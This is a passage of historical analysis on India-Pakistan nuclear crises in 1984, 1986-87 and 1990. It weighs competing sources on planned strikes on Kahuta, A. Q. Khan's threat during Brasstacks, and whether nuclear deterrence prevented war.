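A second, weaker piece of evidence was that a satellite had failed to find two squadrons of Indian fighter-bombers where they should have been. Claiborne (1984), in *U.S. Official Holds Talks in India on Aid Row*, traced the scare to this failure and attributed the failure to cloud. Indian officials suspected that Washington had leaked the story to help get military aid for Pakistan through Congress.

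The alarm had begun to subside before the public heard of it. McManis's next survey, *Monthly Warning and Forecast Meetings for August 1984*, is dated 7 September and reports few new signs of hostilities. India had withdrawn some troops from Punjab, the state bordering Pakistan where it was fighting Sikh militants, and Gandhi had toned down her rhetoric. There had still been clashes in northern Kashmir, and tension remained high.

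Five days later President Reagan signed a letter asking Zia to keep uranium enrichment to five per cent. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, published the letter together with draft talking points for Deane Hinton, the ambassador who was to deliver it. According to the draft, Washington judged it "likely that at some point India will take military action" against the Pakistani programme. The draft gave no date for an attack, though it sounds more alarming than McManis's August warning. The threat was also useful to the officials who wrote the draft, because they wanted Zia to accept international safeguards on his nuclear plants. The draft offered prompt American help in discouraging or deterring an Indian attack as he moved towards accepting them. Press accounts have since said that Reagan gave Zia the warning. Burr, more cautiously, says it is still unknown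 whether Hinton made the offer of help.

When American senators visited Islamabad in November, a senior Pakistani diplomat told them that Hinton had "mentioned" a nuclear umbrella, meaning a promise to protect Pakistan with American nuclear weapons. Hinton, who was present, denied it, and another Pakistani official attributed the claim to a misunderstanding. Two of Gandhi's bodyguards had killed her on 31 October, before the senators' visit.

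### What might have held India back

The best-supported explanation for India's restraint is that it feared retaliation against its own reactors. American analysts recorded this fear among Indian officials in 1981, and in December 1982 the *Washington Post* reported that Gandhi had considered a strike but held back because Pakistan could do equal damage to Indian nuclear centres. India's main nuclear research centre is at Trombay, on the edge of Bombay. A raid on Kahuta would release little radioactivity, but a raid on a reactor at Trombay could be a catastrophe, so it would have been a bad exchange for India even if its own strike succeeded.

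A book by the journalists Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark, summarised in Dawn's *Israel planned to hit Kahuta from India's Jamnagar base*, gives a more dramatic account. In February 1983, they say, Indian officers secretly visited Israel to buy electronic equipment to use against Kahuta's air defences. That autumn Munir Ahmad Khan, the head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, met the Indian nuclear scientist Raja Ramanna in Vienna and warned him that Pakistan would attack Trombay if India hit Kahuta. India put its plan on hold. Israel then offered to carry out the raid itself from Indian bases, and Gandhi approved in March 1984. By this account, India and Israel backed down after the CIA tipped off Zia and the State Department warned India.

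The Vienna warning fits what is known of Indian fears, but the claim that Gandhi approved a strike in March 1984 is much harder to accept. Richard Barlow, a former CIA officer, has said that she did not approve a joint strike with Israel, but Business Today's *Would've solved a lot* (2025) also reports that Barlow knew of the plan only second-hand. Neither version is supported by an Indian document.

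American pressure may have contributed, though the public pressure came too late to explain why tension had eased by early September. On 10 October Hinton told an audience in Lahore that the United States would "not be neutral" if India committed flagrant aggression, but added that he could not be sure American help would arrive in time. India protested, and the American embassy in Delhi said that people had misinterpreted him. If Washington warned India privately in the spring, as Levy and Scott-Clark claim, that warning could have mattered more. But in that case American displeasure would have restrained India, and Pakistan's nuclear programme would have been the cause of the quarrel.

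Pakistan's air defences are a less convincing reason. In an assessment from about November 1984, quoted in Swarajya's *India Could've Destroyed Pakistan's Nuclear Plants With Its Superior Air Power*, the CIA concluded that an Indian air strike could stop Pakistan from producing nuclear weapons "for several years". *Pakistan reactor was bomb target*, a 1987 newspaper report, quotes other analysts who thought the Indian air force could not bomb Kahuta accurately enough to be sure of destroying it. How Indian commanders rated their chances is unknown. Even on the CIA's more optimistic view, a strike would only have delayed Pakistan, and it would probably have started a war.

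It is also possible that Gandhi listened to advice to strike and asked for plans but never came close to using them. The Indian evidence for anything more is very thin: a feasibility study, remarks by unnamed officials in American reports, and a book by two foreign journalists. Indian officials tended to keep nuclear decisions off paper, so the lack of a written order does not prove that she never approved a strike, but without one, the claim that she did has little support.

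### Was it deterrence?

Pakistan wanted its nuclear programme to deter India. The State Department's *Pakistan* (1983), a report on the country's security planning, includes the idea of threatening punishment so severe that India would not attack. However, there is no good evidence that India believed in 1984 that Pakistan had a usable bomb. Gandhi's advisers apparently spoke of material for weapons, which is an earlier stage. Even if Feroz Khan is right that Pakistan had a large bomb for its C-130s by that year, nobody has shown that Indian leaders knew about it.

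India probably received a threat in time, if the account of the Vienna meeting is accurate. Pakistan threatened to bomb Trombay with ordinary aircraft, a threat it could have made without enriching any uranium. It did not publicly warn that it would "retaliate with all available resources" until 1985, according to a news story reposted by Sikh Heritage Education.

The threat could have changed Gandhi's mind only if she had meant to attack, which remains unproven. The fear of reprisals against Indian reactors was real enough to have influenced her, and it may well have been decisive if she was seriously tempted. In that case, 1984 would be an example of conventional deterrence in which nuclear plants were the targets. The episode does not support the claim that an undeclared Pakistani bomb prevented a war.

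### The agreement not to attack nuclear facilities

Both governments had reason to rule out such raids. In December 1985 Zia and Rajiv Gandhi, who had succeeded his mother, agreed orally in Delhi that neither country would attack the other's nuclear installations. According to the *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026) from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries signed an agreement to this effect on 31 December 1988, and it entered into force on 27 January 1991. The crises of 1986–87 and 1990 both occurred after the oral pledge but before it became binding.

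The agreement forbids each country to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations, or to help anyone else do so. It covers enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as reactors, so it protects the kind of plant India had most reason to bomb. Every 1 January the two governments exchange lists of the sites covered. The lists give the sites' locations but not how much uranium or plutonium they have produced, and neither side has a right to inspect. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* reports that each has questioned whether the other's list is complete. India has proposed extending the ban to civilian and economic targets, but Pakistan has consistently refused.

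The exchange has nevertheless continued through every crisis since it began in 1992. On 1 January 2026, less than eight months after the two countries fought in May 2025, their diplomats exchanged the lists for the 35th consecutive year (Husain, 2026, *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets*).

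## The Brasstacks crisis of 1986–87 and A. Q. Khan's threat

In the winter of 1986–87 India held the largest military exercise in its history, Brasstacks, in the desert state of Rajasthan, which borders Pakistan. Pakistan moved its own forces towards the frontier, and in January 1987 the two armies faced each other at close range before their governments agreed to pull back. During the stand-off A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment project, told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb and might use it. Khan spoke about five days after the tension had peaked, and no newspaper printed his words until March, but many Pakistanis have believed ever since that his threat stopped an Indian attack.

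### The exercise in Rajasthan

*Krishnaswamy Sundarji* (Sharma, 2026) summarises a new biography of the general by the military historian Probal Dasgupta. According to Dasgupta, Rajiv Gandhi asked at a briefing in the summer of 1986 whether India had ever tested its ability to mobilise for war. It had not, so he approved India's largest military exercise up to then. Sundarji, who had become army chief that February, led it. He had created India's first mechanised force, and he wanted the army to practise stopping a Pakistani offensive and then carrying the war into Pakistan.

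The first three of the exercise's four phases caused no alarm. Officers began with maps in Delhi, held a computerised war game in November, and worked out procedures for communications, electronic warfare and landings from the sea. The fourth phase, planned for February and March 1987, required huge movements of tanks and of troops with live ammunition. Two forces representing India and Pakistan were to fight a mock battle over an area of about 160 by 240 kilometres, parallel to the real border.

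Estimates of troop numbers vary widely. Dasgupta mentions 400,000 in Free Press Journal's *India's Most Dangerous Decade* (2026), Sharma gives a target of more than 500,000, and EurAsian Times' *How Pakistani Nuclear Scientist AQ Khan Played A Vital Role In Averting* gives about 600,000. Some figures may include forces India moved to the border later. Even the lowest is more than three times the roughly 125,000 troops in NATO's Autumn Forge manoeuvres, which Sundarji hoped to surpass.

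India's director of military operations told his Pakistani counterpart that troops would be moving to Rajasthan, and in November Gandhi assured Pakistan's prime minister, Muhammad Khan Junejo, that India was not preparing an attack. But Pakistani officers gave more weight to the size and position of the force. A document from Pakistan's army headquarters, cited by the analyst Shuja Nawaz, describes Brasstacks as a plan to cut Pakistan in two by driving through a 500-kilometre corridor between Bahawalpur and Khairpur. Pakistan had lost its eastern wing only 15 years before, and President Zia feared that a quick Indian advance would encourage separatists in Sindh and Balochistan. American military attachés in Delhi thought Pakistan would last no more than a month in a war unless India stopped or made a major mistake.

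### Pakistan's counter-deployment

Pakistan was also holding winter exercises, one in the south and one in the north. They finished by December, but Indian intelligence noticed that Pakistan's southern reserve had stayed in the field, ready for combat. Indian commanders at first thought this a natural precaution. According to a 2018 Dawn column by a former editor of the newspaper, Aslam Beg, then a lieutenant general, proposed that Pakistan should not rush large reinforcements to the threatened stretch of border. If India attacked there, Pakistan would invade farther north, in Jammu and Kashmir. The army deployed accordingly. The plan was defensive in purpose, but Indian officers could see only Pakistani troops approaching one of the most sensitive parts of their frontier. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Brasstacks Crisis* (2022), Pakistan also put its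 nuclear installations on high alert.

India then lost track of a Pakistani armoured division, according to Grant Smith, who ran the State Department's India office at the time and was later interviewed for ADST, an American collection of diplomats' oral histories. The Indians believed the division had moved to a threatening position near their border, but it was farther back, covering the routes an invader might take. India was reacting to an advance that had not happened, while Pakistan was reacting to an Indian exercise. Smith said the situation began to remind American officials of 1914.

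The two armies had a hotline for such situations, and a call might have cleared this up. But the Dawn column recalls an Indian magazine report that nobody used it for 45 days, from some time in December until 23 January. *Brasstacks and Beyond* (Bajpai, Chari and colleagues, 1997), the most thorough study of the crisis, found that officers avoided the hotline because they thought the other side might use it to deceive them. Five scholars from India, Pakistan and the United States wrote the study.

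### The peak and the withdrawal

In January Sundarji ordered Indian troops into defensive positions along the border. Each side now had forces within firing range of the other, and each could describe its deployment as a response to the other's. Gandhi's office told Sundarji to explain the Indian deployment to the press. He and Arun Singh, the junior defence minister, said that India was willing to negotiate a joint withdrawal.

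The tension seems to have peaked on 23 January, when the two governments agreed to hold talks and began using the hotline again. Gandhi took the opportunity to move his finance minister, V. P. Singh, to the defence ministry. According to a contemporary newspaper report on Sikh Heritage Education, several commentators thought Gandhi had been looking for an excuse to move Singh, whose tax raids had angered prominent businessmen. Changing his defence minister for such a reason would have been quite a risk if Gandhi had expected war within days.

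Pakistan's foreign secretary, Abdul Sattar, then led a team of ten to Delhi to negotiate with Alfred Gonsalves, the acting head of India's diplomatic service. The two men and their military advisers worked out the details during February. Zia came to India that month to watch a cricket match with Gandhi, which let the two leaders be seen together in a friendly setting. On 2 March the negotiators agreed to withdraw troops from all the frontier positions.

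American officials played a small part. They sent no special envoy and kept their public statements mild, partly because Smith and his colleague on the Pakistan desk trusted the two governments to manage the crisis. They told the Indians that the missing division was not where India thought it was, but did not say where it was. Robert Oakley, then on the staff of the National Security Council, recalled checking alarming reports for both governments and denying those that satellites and other sources did not support. Smith later heard at a conference on the crisis that this information had helped. These are American accounts of American success, but the mistake about the division helped cause the escalation, so correcting it plausibly helped ease the crisis.

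### Did Sundarji want a war?

Lieutenant General P. N. Hoon, who led India's Western Command during the crisis, later wrote in his memoirs that Brasstacks was a plan to create the conditions for a fourth war with Pakistan, not an exercise. He added that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know how warlike the situation had become. Mani Shankar Aiyar, a politician close to the Gandhi family, has gone further and claimed that Gandhi knew nothing of Brasstacks. This is hard to believe if, as Dasgupta writes, Gandhi had asked for the exercise and wanted it to be unusually large. Hoon's account of what Gandhi knew is easier to accept, because Gandhi could have approved an exercise and then lost track of where it was leading.

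Other accounts of the government support this. Smith learned afterwards that Gandhi had been relying on a "kitchen cabinet" of advisers and had not fully coordinated his ministries. Hoyt, in *India and crisis management*, writes that the planners at least partly excluded the foreign ministry and that nobody in India seems to have foreseen that the later stages of the exercise might cause a crisis. If Hoyt is right, Sundarji cannot have designed Brasstacks to provoke a Pakistani response, although a very small group could have had such a plan without telling other officials.

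A more specific theory is that Sundarji wanted to provoke Pakistan into reacting so that India would have a pretext for a preventive strike on Pakistani nuclear sites. Several retellings attribute this theory to the American scholars Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz but cite no Indian order or witness. Dasgupta mentions a version in which Indian forces would have driven through the desert to Kahuta. This makes little sense geographically, because Kahuta is near Islamabad, in the north of Pakistan, and Dasgupta himself puts it 500 miles from the border. An air raid would have been a much easier way to reach it and would not have required several hundred thousand soldiers in Rajasthan.

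India would more plausibly have bombed Kahuta once a war had started for other reasons. In 1981 the CIA had said it expected India to do so in any general war. But in a declassified assessment in the National Security Archive, written while Rajiv Gandhi was in office, American analysts put the chance of war between the two countries as only slight. They considered an accidental war unlikely, and a war started by Indian strikes on all of Pakistan's nuclear weapons facilities even less likely.

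India had at least one real plan for an offensive, Operation Trident, which was meant to capture Gilgit and Skardu, in Pakistani-held Kashmir, and some territory in Punjab. Dasgupta says India shelved it because the troops would have had to break through established defences on the way to Skardu. Some people believe Brasstacks was a smokescreen for Trident, which would at least explain why India drew so much attention to the desert. Hoyt writes that Gandhi chose "cricket diplomacy" over Trident, so he evidently regards the plan as an option open to Gandhi. Very little about it is public, and nobody has shown that Gandhi approved it and then changed his mind.

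Sundarji maintained that India had no intention of attacking in January but was ready to strike deep into Pakistan if Pakistan attacked first. He would have said this even if it were false, but it fits the exercise he designed, and Dasgupta concludes that Brasstacks was a show of strength. Bajpai and colleagues allow that India may have had "larger, open-ended goals". Most likely, Sundarji and perhaps Gandhi wanted to frighten Pakistan and had plans they could use if fighting broke out, but had not decided to start it.

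### Khan's conversation with Kuldip Nayar

Kuldip Nayar, a well-known Indian journalist, had been trying to interview Khan for years. In late January he flew to Islamabad for the wedding celebrations of Mushahid Hussain, editor of the Pakistani newspaper the *Muslim*. Hussain met him at the airport and whispered that he had a special present for him, which turned out to be a meeting with Khan. Nayar's book dates the meeting to 27 January, but Khan and most other accounts date it to the 28th. Both dates are after the agreement to hold talks.

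In *The Father of Pakistan's Atomic Bomb*, the Deccan Herald's extract from the book, Nayar describes driving up to a house surrounded by security men, none of whom asked his name or searched him. Hussain had told him not to take notes or use a tape recorder. Khan was happy to talk about himself but avoided every question about whether Pakistan had made a bomb.

To provoke Khan, Nayar invented a conversation in which Homi Sethna, a former head of India's nuclear programme, told him not to waste his time because Pakistan had neither the men nor the material for a bomb. Khan pounded the table and shouted, "Tell them we have it, we have it." When Nayar objected that Pakistan had never tested one, Khan said that it had done so in the laboratory and did not need an explosion. He then warned that Pakistan would use the bomb if India ever drove it "to the wall, as you did in East Pakistan". According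 to Nayar, Hussain looked distraught.

Khan later gave a much tamer version, telling the BBC that the conversation was "just some gossip over tea" in which he had said that Pakistan could make bombs in a very short time and that three or four would be enough for each side. There was no recording, so the only source for the exact words is Nayar, who wrote them down from memory at his hotel. At Khan's suggestion, Nayar also filled out the article with material Khan had already published. But Hussain confirmed the essentials in 1994, and he had less reason than Nayar to exaggerate, because he had lost his job over the story.

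Nayar then spent about five weeks offering the story to newspapers. *Nuclear Signaling in South Asia* (Chari 2013), the most careful attempt to reconstruct the affair, reports that people who knew about it thought money caused the delay. Khan put the price at £20,000. The London *Observer* published the article on 1 March, one day before the final withdrawal agreement.

Pakistan denied the report at once. Khan called the interview "false and concocted" in a statement, but had to admit to a social chat after Hussain told a British reporter that the meeting had lasted about an hour. Junejo, who seems not to have known of the interview in advance, was furious and talked of closing the *Muslim*. Hussain resigned under government pressure, but the newspaper survived. American legislators toughened the conditions for aid to Pakistan.

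### When India heard

The Indian government may have learned of the threat before it was published. Chari, who co-wrote *Brasstacks and Beyond*, later asked Nayar whether he had kept it to himself until March. Nayar was evasive. Hussain scoffed at the idea, saying Nayar must have "regurgitated" the threat to the Indian embassy. An embassy official told Chari that Nayar had asked for an urgent meeting with the ambassador, S. K. Singh, and that the official had collected him from his hotel and taken him there. In other accounts, too, Nayar went to the embassy straight after the interview.

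Chari therefore concludes that Delhi knew of the threat almost immediately. This corrects *Brasstacks and Beyond*, which found that the threat did not reach India during the crisis. The correction matters because at the end of January large forces were still in the field and negotiators had only begun to arrange their withdrawal. The threat might have made India more willing to compromise, but it came too late to explain why India had agreed to negotiate.

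### Who was behind the message?

Hussain very probably could not have taken an Indian reporter to Khan's house without official permission. The army guarded Khan closely, and the guards on the road had reportedly beaten up a French journalist a few days earlier. Years later Hussain told Nayar that the meeting had been set up to send India a message, but this does not establish who set it up.

According to the *Dawn* columnist, people in Islamabad assumed at the time that General K. M. Arif, who ran the army under Zia and was responsible for the security of the nuclear programme, must have approved or even instigated the interview. A 2013 report in the *Indian Express*, which Chari discusses, named Beg instead. According to the report, Beg recruited Hussain to let Khan "showcase" Pakistan's deterrent, but Khan spoiled the plan by losing his temper and saying far more than he was supposed to.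 This agrees well with Nayar's impression that Khan had permission to hint but not to confirm. It would also fit Beg's later habit of crediting the bomb with deterring India, although his enthusiasm for nuclear deterrence also makes him an easy person to name afterwards.

In Chari's judgment, neither Arif nor Zia seems to have known of the meeting. Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier, writes in his history of the Pakistani bomb that Zia severely reprimanded A. Q. Khan. Zia also moved the weapons work from A. Q. Khan's laboratory back to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, under the much more discreet Munir Ahmad Khan. If Zia had ordered the threat, he might have staged a reprimand for the Americans' benefit, but he would hardly have reorganised the weapons programme to make it convincing. The most reasonable guess is that some senior officers wanted a hint to reach Delhi and that A. Q. Khan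 turned it into a threat.

### The minister's warning

Pakistan may also have made an official threat. The Kargil Committee's *From Surprise To Reckoning* (2000) states that Zain Noorani, Pakistan's minister of state for foreign affairs, conveyed a nuclear threat to Singh in Islamabad "at the time of" Brasstacks. This would be much better evidence of deterrence than the Khan interview, because Noorani spoke for the government and was addressing India's representative.

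The committee drew partly on statements by former foreign secretaries. Singh later held that post, so he may have been the source. He had been investigating Kahuta for Gandhi since 1985 and would have taken a nuclear warning seriously. But the published summary gives neither the date of the conversation nor Noorani's words. If they spoke before 23 January, the warning could have contributed to India's decision to negotiate. If they spoke afterwards, it came too late to affect that decision, as Khan's did.

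Noorani did make a public threat at about this time, but not a nuclear one. On 6 February, the World Sikh News (1987) quoted him as saying that India was still moving troops to the border in Punjab and that Pakistan would retaliate unless it withdrew them. He may have said something similar to Singh in private, and Singh, who knew a good deal about Kahuta, may have read a nuclear threat into the word "retaliate". Dasgupta's biography mentions another version, in which Zia let India know that Pakistan could inflict serious damage if attacked. This too could refer to conventional bombs, or it could be Noorani's message attributed to his president.

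The committee's claim deserves more attention, and it may well be right that there was an official warning. But nobody has produced Singh's report to Delhi or shown that Gandhi changed a decision after reading it.

### Zia's two statements

Another popular story is that Zia threatened Gandhi in person at the cricket match in Jaipur. In the version that EurAsian Times repeats, Zia said he would order a nuclear attack unless the Indian army withdrew immediately, and a panicked Gandhi ordered the withdrawal. Negotiators had already been discussing a withdrawal for weeks, so although Zia could have said something menacing at the match, it cannot have started those talks.

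On 30 March, after the crisis was over, Zia told *Time* magazine that "Pakistan has the capability to build the Bomb whenever it wishes", and added that it did not intend to do so. His statement was more authoritative than Khan's but less explicit, because Khan had said that Pakistan had a bomb and described when it would use one, while Zia claimed only the ability to build one and threatened nobody. Chari, however, regards Zia's statement as the more explicit threat, prompted by India's evident lack of concern. Zia's wording did not contradict the finding, required by American law before Pakistan could receive aid, that the country possessed no nuclear device.

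The main claims compare as follows.

| Message | When India received it | Content | Main weakness as evidence of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noorani to Singh | During the crisis; date unknown | A nuclear threat, in the Kargil Committee's summary | No published text |
| Khan to Nayar | Probably the same day, 27 or 28 January | Pakistan has the bomb and will use it if driven to the wall | Too late to explain the talks; authority unclear |
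| Zia to Gandhi in Jaipur | February | Nuclear attack unless India withdraws | Poorly sourced; talks already under way |
| Zia to *Time* | 30 March | Pakistan can build a bomb when it wishes | Crisis over; no threat to use one |

### What Indian leaders believed about Pakistan's bomb

*Brasstacks and Beyond* quotes Sundarji as saying that Pakistan had been doing "some work" in the nuclear field to gain leverage with the Americans but was far from having a deliverable weapon. He was one of the few Indian soldiers who had studied nuclear matters, so his opinion carries weight. It also fits the lack of evidence that Pakistan could deliver a bomb in early 1987. Even Khan has said, in the Express Tribune's *‘I saved my country from nuclear blackmail’* (2011), that Pakistan perfected its delivery system only in the early 1990s. But Sundarji was speaking years later and had reason to play the danger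 down, since Brasstacks would look reckless if he had thought in 1987 that Pakistan could drop a nuclear bomb.

India's civilian leaders may have been more worried. They had known about the enrichment programme since the late 1970s, so Brasstacks was arguably a nuclear crisis after all. The Kargil Committee heard that India's foreign intelligence service, the Research and Analysis Wing, credited Pakistan with enough enriched uranium for one or two cores as early as 1981–82. American estimates suggest this was several years too early, but the belief could have deterred India even if it was wrong. Reagan had also reportedly told Gandhi in 1985 that Pakistan already had a bomb.

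Knowing about a programme is different from believing that it has produced a usable weapon, which weakens this argument. If Gandhi believed Reagan, he still approved the largest exercise in Indian history near the border of a country he thought had the bomb. He may have felt safe because he did not plan to attack, or because he doubted that Pakistan could deliver a bomb. Neither possibility suggests that the bomb restrained him much in the autumn of 1986.

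Nuclear fears may have helped start the crisis, even if nuclear threats did little to end it. Hoyt suggests several explanations for Gandhi's opportunism in 1986, including inexperience, the influence of two senior advisers, and a possible wish to influence Pakistan before its nuclear capability became real. If the last explanation is right, Pakistan's unfinished bomb was a reason for Indian pressure, as it had been in the 1984 scare. This is conjecture, but it fits the timing of Brasstacks better than the idea that a finished bomb deterred Gandhi.

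### Was India deterred?

Pakistanis have generally been more confident that the threat worked. EurAsian Times reports that after the *Observer* article appeared, many people in Pakistan believed it had prevented a major Indian attack. The article cannot have done so, because the talks had begun a month earlier. Khan has claimed credit for the conversation itself, which is at least consistent with Nayar's visit to the embassy. But this claim is hard to reconcile with his account of only gossiping over tea about how quickly Pakistan could make bombs, which would not have been much of a threat.

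Khan also says that a few weeks before Brasstacks he wrote to Zia that Pakistan could build a bomb at ten days' notice, and that this gave Zia the confidence to threaten Gandhi. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) quotes an earlier interview in which Khan described a very similar letter, dated 10 December 1984, that promised a weapon within a week. Khan may have written two letters, or he may have moved the date of a single letter closer to the crisis.

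*Brasstacks and Beyond* concluded that "the nuclear question was not a real issue" during the exercise. Indian officials worried more that an accident or misunderstanding would start a conventional war. Chari's later discovery about the embassy does not overturn this, because he found that Delhi received Khan's message and ignored it. The evidence for the other explanations is also stronger. Pakistan's troops were already in position by 23 January, and some Pakistanis think that Beg's unexpected deployment in the north did more than Khan to discourage India. Fear of an accidental war gave both governments a reason to talk, and the Americans helped to remove one of the misunderstandings.

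On the present evidence, 1987 is a poor example of undeclared nuclear weapons preventing a war. For deterrence to have worked, India must have decided to attack, and a threat must have come early enough to reverse that decision. The evidence for such a decision is weak. Only Noorani's threat could have come early enough, and its date is unknown. The bomb may still have influenced Gandhi, who confided in very few people about nuclear matters.

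### Unofficial and deniable threats

Pakistan had a good reason to send its warning through a scientist and a journalist. An open nuclear threat from the government would have endangered American aid, whereas the government could disown something Khan had said over tea. But this also made the threat easy for India to ignore, because Indian officials could not tell whether Khan was speaking for Zia, for a few generals or only for himself. He was known to be vain, and he had personal reasons to exaggerate what his laboratory had achieved.

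Nayar thought Khan had let slip something he was supposed to conceal, and an apparent slip can be more convincing than an official announcement. But anyone who learned that the meeting had been arranged would have to wonder whether the outburst was staged. Nayar took Hussain's shocked face as proof that Khan had gone too far, but only Nayar had seen it. His account reached Delhi as a second-hand report of a provoked boast.

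It was also unclear whom the message was for. Chari and his co-authors pointed out in *Four Crises and a Peace Process* (2007) that Khan could have been addressing India, the United States or the Pakistani public. Sundarji thought that Pakistan's nuclear work in general was meant to gain leverage in Washington. If the interview was meant to make the United States put more pressure on India, it backfired. The earlier study found that it made the direction of Pakistan's programme harder for the United States to ignore, and the immediate result was more trouble over aid.

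Khan's condition was also vague. A threat to use the bomb if India drove Pakistan to the wall, as in 1971, might cover an attempt to cut the country in half, but it would not obviously cover a limited attack on Skardu or an air raid on Kahuta. An Indian planner could have concluded that India could still do either without provoking a nuclear response.

Chari wonders how India would have reacted if Khan's threat had arrived before the crisis eased. India might have ignored the message, hurried to negotiate, or attacked first along the border. He thinks nobody can say with confidence, because the two governments had no earlier practice to guide them. He argues that they should agree in advance on channels for nuclear messages. In 1987 they already had a telephone channel for military messages, but neither side trusted it enough to use it for 45 days.

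### The two programmes after 1987

The crisis had a considerable effect on both countries' nuclear programmes, although Khan's threat may have done little to change the course of the crisis. Bajpai and colleagues concluded that the crisis probably led Pakistan to turn its capability into weapons. *Four Crises and a Peace Process* found that it accelerated the work of both countries. This is consistent with when Chowdhury says Gandhi decided to speed up India's work, though the Brasstacks scare was probably not Gandhi's only reason.

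The two governments also drew different lessons from the crisis. According to the Kargil Committee, Pakistani statements and writings show that from at least 1987 Pakistan was convinced that its nuclear capability would deter India's stronger conventional forces. Indian officials had dismissed this capability and did not think it had deterred them. Beg, who held the Pakistani view more firmly than most, became head of the army after Zia died in a plane crash in August 1988.

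## The 1990 Kashmir crisis and the disputed nuclear alert

In the spring of 1990, an uprising in Indian-held Kashmir raised tensions between India and Pakistan, and American officials feared another full-scale war. President George H. W. Bush sent an envoy, Robert Gates, to both capitals in May, and the crisis was over by the end of June. The American journalist Seymour Hersh (1993) later reported in the *New Yorker* article *On the Nuclear Edge* that Pakistan had secretly put nuclear weapons on alert and that Gates had prevented a nuclear war. Most of the diplomats and officers who dealt with the crisis reject this account, but their denials do not address all of its claims.

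### The uprising

The Kashmir dispute had been fairly quiet since the war of 1965. In December 1989 militants kidnapped the daughter of India's home minister. The following month Indian police fired on demonstrators who wanted independence and killed 50 of them, according to Hersh. Hundreds more Kashmiris had died by late April. Hersh found no evidence that Pakistan had started the uprising, but by early spring Pakistan was running at least 30 camps on its territory, where Kashmiri fighters trained before crossing the Line of Control. India could fight them inside Kashmir or send troops or aircraft across the line to destroy the camps.

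Both governments were too weak to risk looking soft. V. P. Singh, the Indian prime minister, depended on the votes of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party that wanted the camps destroyed. In Pakistan, Benazir Bhutto's party held 92 of 215 seats, and she shared power with President Ghulam Ishaq Khan and the army chief, General Aslam Beg. India's president, R. Venkataraman, said Bhutto "was not master of the situation", according to a British record in the FCO Hong Kong Department's *Hong Kong nationality international support 1990* (1990).

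### Yaqub Khan's talks in Delhi

In January Pakistan's foreign minister, Yaqub Khan, went to Delhi with instructions to deliver a "tough message" on Kashmir. Chari and colleagues describe three meetings. At the first, Yaqub Khan told his Indian counterpart, I. K. Gujral, that Kashmiris should be free to choose whether to stay with India. Gujral's colleagues thought he had answered too mildly. Singh was firmer when he met Yaqub Khan, and after dinner that evening Gujral warned Pakistan to keep out of Kashmir.

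Over dinner, Gujral recited lines by the poet Faiz Ahmed Faiz about lovers who had lost each other, and Yaqub Khan replied with lines about lovers separated by circumstances. Some Indians took this as a veiled warning. Yaqub Khan is also supposed to have said that "the clouds are roaring with thunder" and that there was lightning in the skies. In a blunter Pakistani version, he set India a deadline and said that the subcontinent would otherwise be "set on fire". None of these phrases mentions nuclear weapons. People who knew Yaqub Khan disagree over whether he was too cultivated to make such a threat or well suited to making it indirectly.

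Singh seems to have taken the possibility seriously. He later asked the air force, but not the army or navy, whether it could guarantee stopping a surprise nuclear attack. The air force said it could not, because a Pakistani aircraft flying at treetop height might evade Indian radar. It added that India would need its own nuclear deterrent. The Americans learned only that the talks had gone badly.

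### Speeches and tanks

On 13 March Bhutto visited Pakistani-held Kashmir, promised a "thousand-year war" in support of the militants and announced a $4 million fund for them. On 10 April Singh told the Indian parliament that the country should be "psychologically prepared" for war. He said that people who spoke of a thousand years of war should consider whether they would last a thousand hours, and added that India would have to match any Pakistani deployment of nuclear weapons. The next day Beg told his corps commanders that India had placed a strike force of up to 100,000 men within 50 miles of the border in Rajasthan.

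He was referring to troops at Mahajan, a desert firing range where India had sent two newly equipped tank units to train in February. Pakistani officers remembered Brasstacks and wondered whether this was the start of another huge exercise or an attack on Sindh. But the tanks would have needed a great deal of bridging equipment to cross the Indira Gandhi Canal, which lay between them and Pakistan. India's two strike corps, the formations it would have used for an invasion, were still at their normal bases.

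Indian officers had a similar worry about Pakistan. In December 1989 Pakistan held Zarb-i-Momin, the largest exercise in its history, in which 200,000 soldiers practised carrying a war into India. General V. N. Sharma, the Indian army chief, believed that many of them had stayed near the border to support the insurgents. Pakistani commanders maintain that they had all returned to base within about five weeks. According to Chari and colleagues, India's own intelligence agencies, citing sources they considered impeccable, agreed with the Pakistanis that the strike corps had not moved. The prime minister's office heard both views and decided to plan for the more dangerous possibility.

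Neither army was ready to invade. India and Pakistan had five armoured divisions between them, and only one was in an unusual place, an Indian division that was rotating its units through Mahajan. India had moved an extra division into Kashmir, but without its artillery or heavy vehicles. The two air forces were a greater concern, because both were on high alert and the fighting on India's western border in 1971 had begun with Pakistani raids on Indian airfields.

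### What the American embassies found

The United States knew a good deal about these movements because both governments let American officers observe them. India invited military attachés from the embassy in Delhi to visit 15 to 20 places and count the tanks there, including those in garages. The attachés made their first tours in February, and their colleagues in Pakistan made similar trips there. The officers found more Indian troops in Kashmir and Punjab, but no sign that either country was preparing an offensive.

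In early April Pakistan complained to Washington that Indian forces had moved into offensive positions. The historian Srinath Raghavan, in an extract published by Youth Ki Awaaz (2018), writes that the American ambassadors in both countries confirmed that this was untrue. Robert Oakley in Islamabad and William Clark in Delhi passed on what their attachés had seen. India's defence secretary, Naresh Chandra, travelled quietly to Islamabad to tell the Pakistanis, "we are not moving". On 25 April Gujral and Yaqub Khan met again, in New York, and agreed to keep the channels between their armies open. Chari and colleagues think this meeting, almost four weeks before Gates arrived, was a turning point.

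American officials remained worried. American intelligence had underestimated Brasstacks, and CIA analysts were determined not to repeat the mistake. They had reports of troop movements, an advancing Pakistani nuclear programme and two unstable governments, but could not combine them into a coherent assessment. According to Chari and colleagues, American intelligence put the chance of war at 10 to 20 per cent, but the CIA told one congressional briefing that it was somewhat less than 50 per cent, so the agencies may not have had an agreed estimate.

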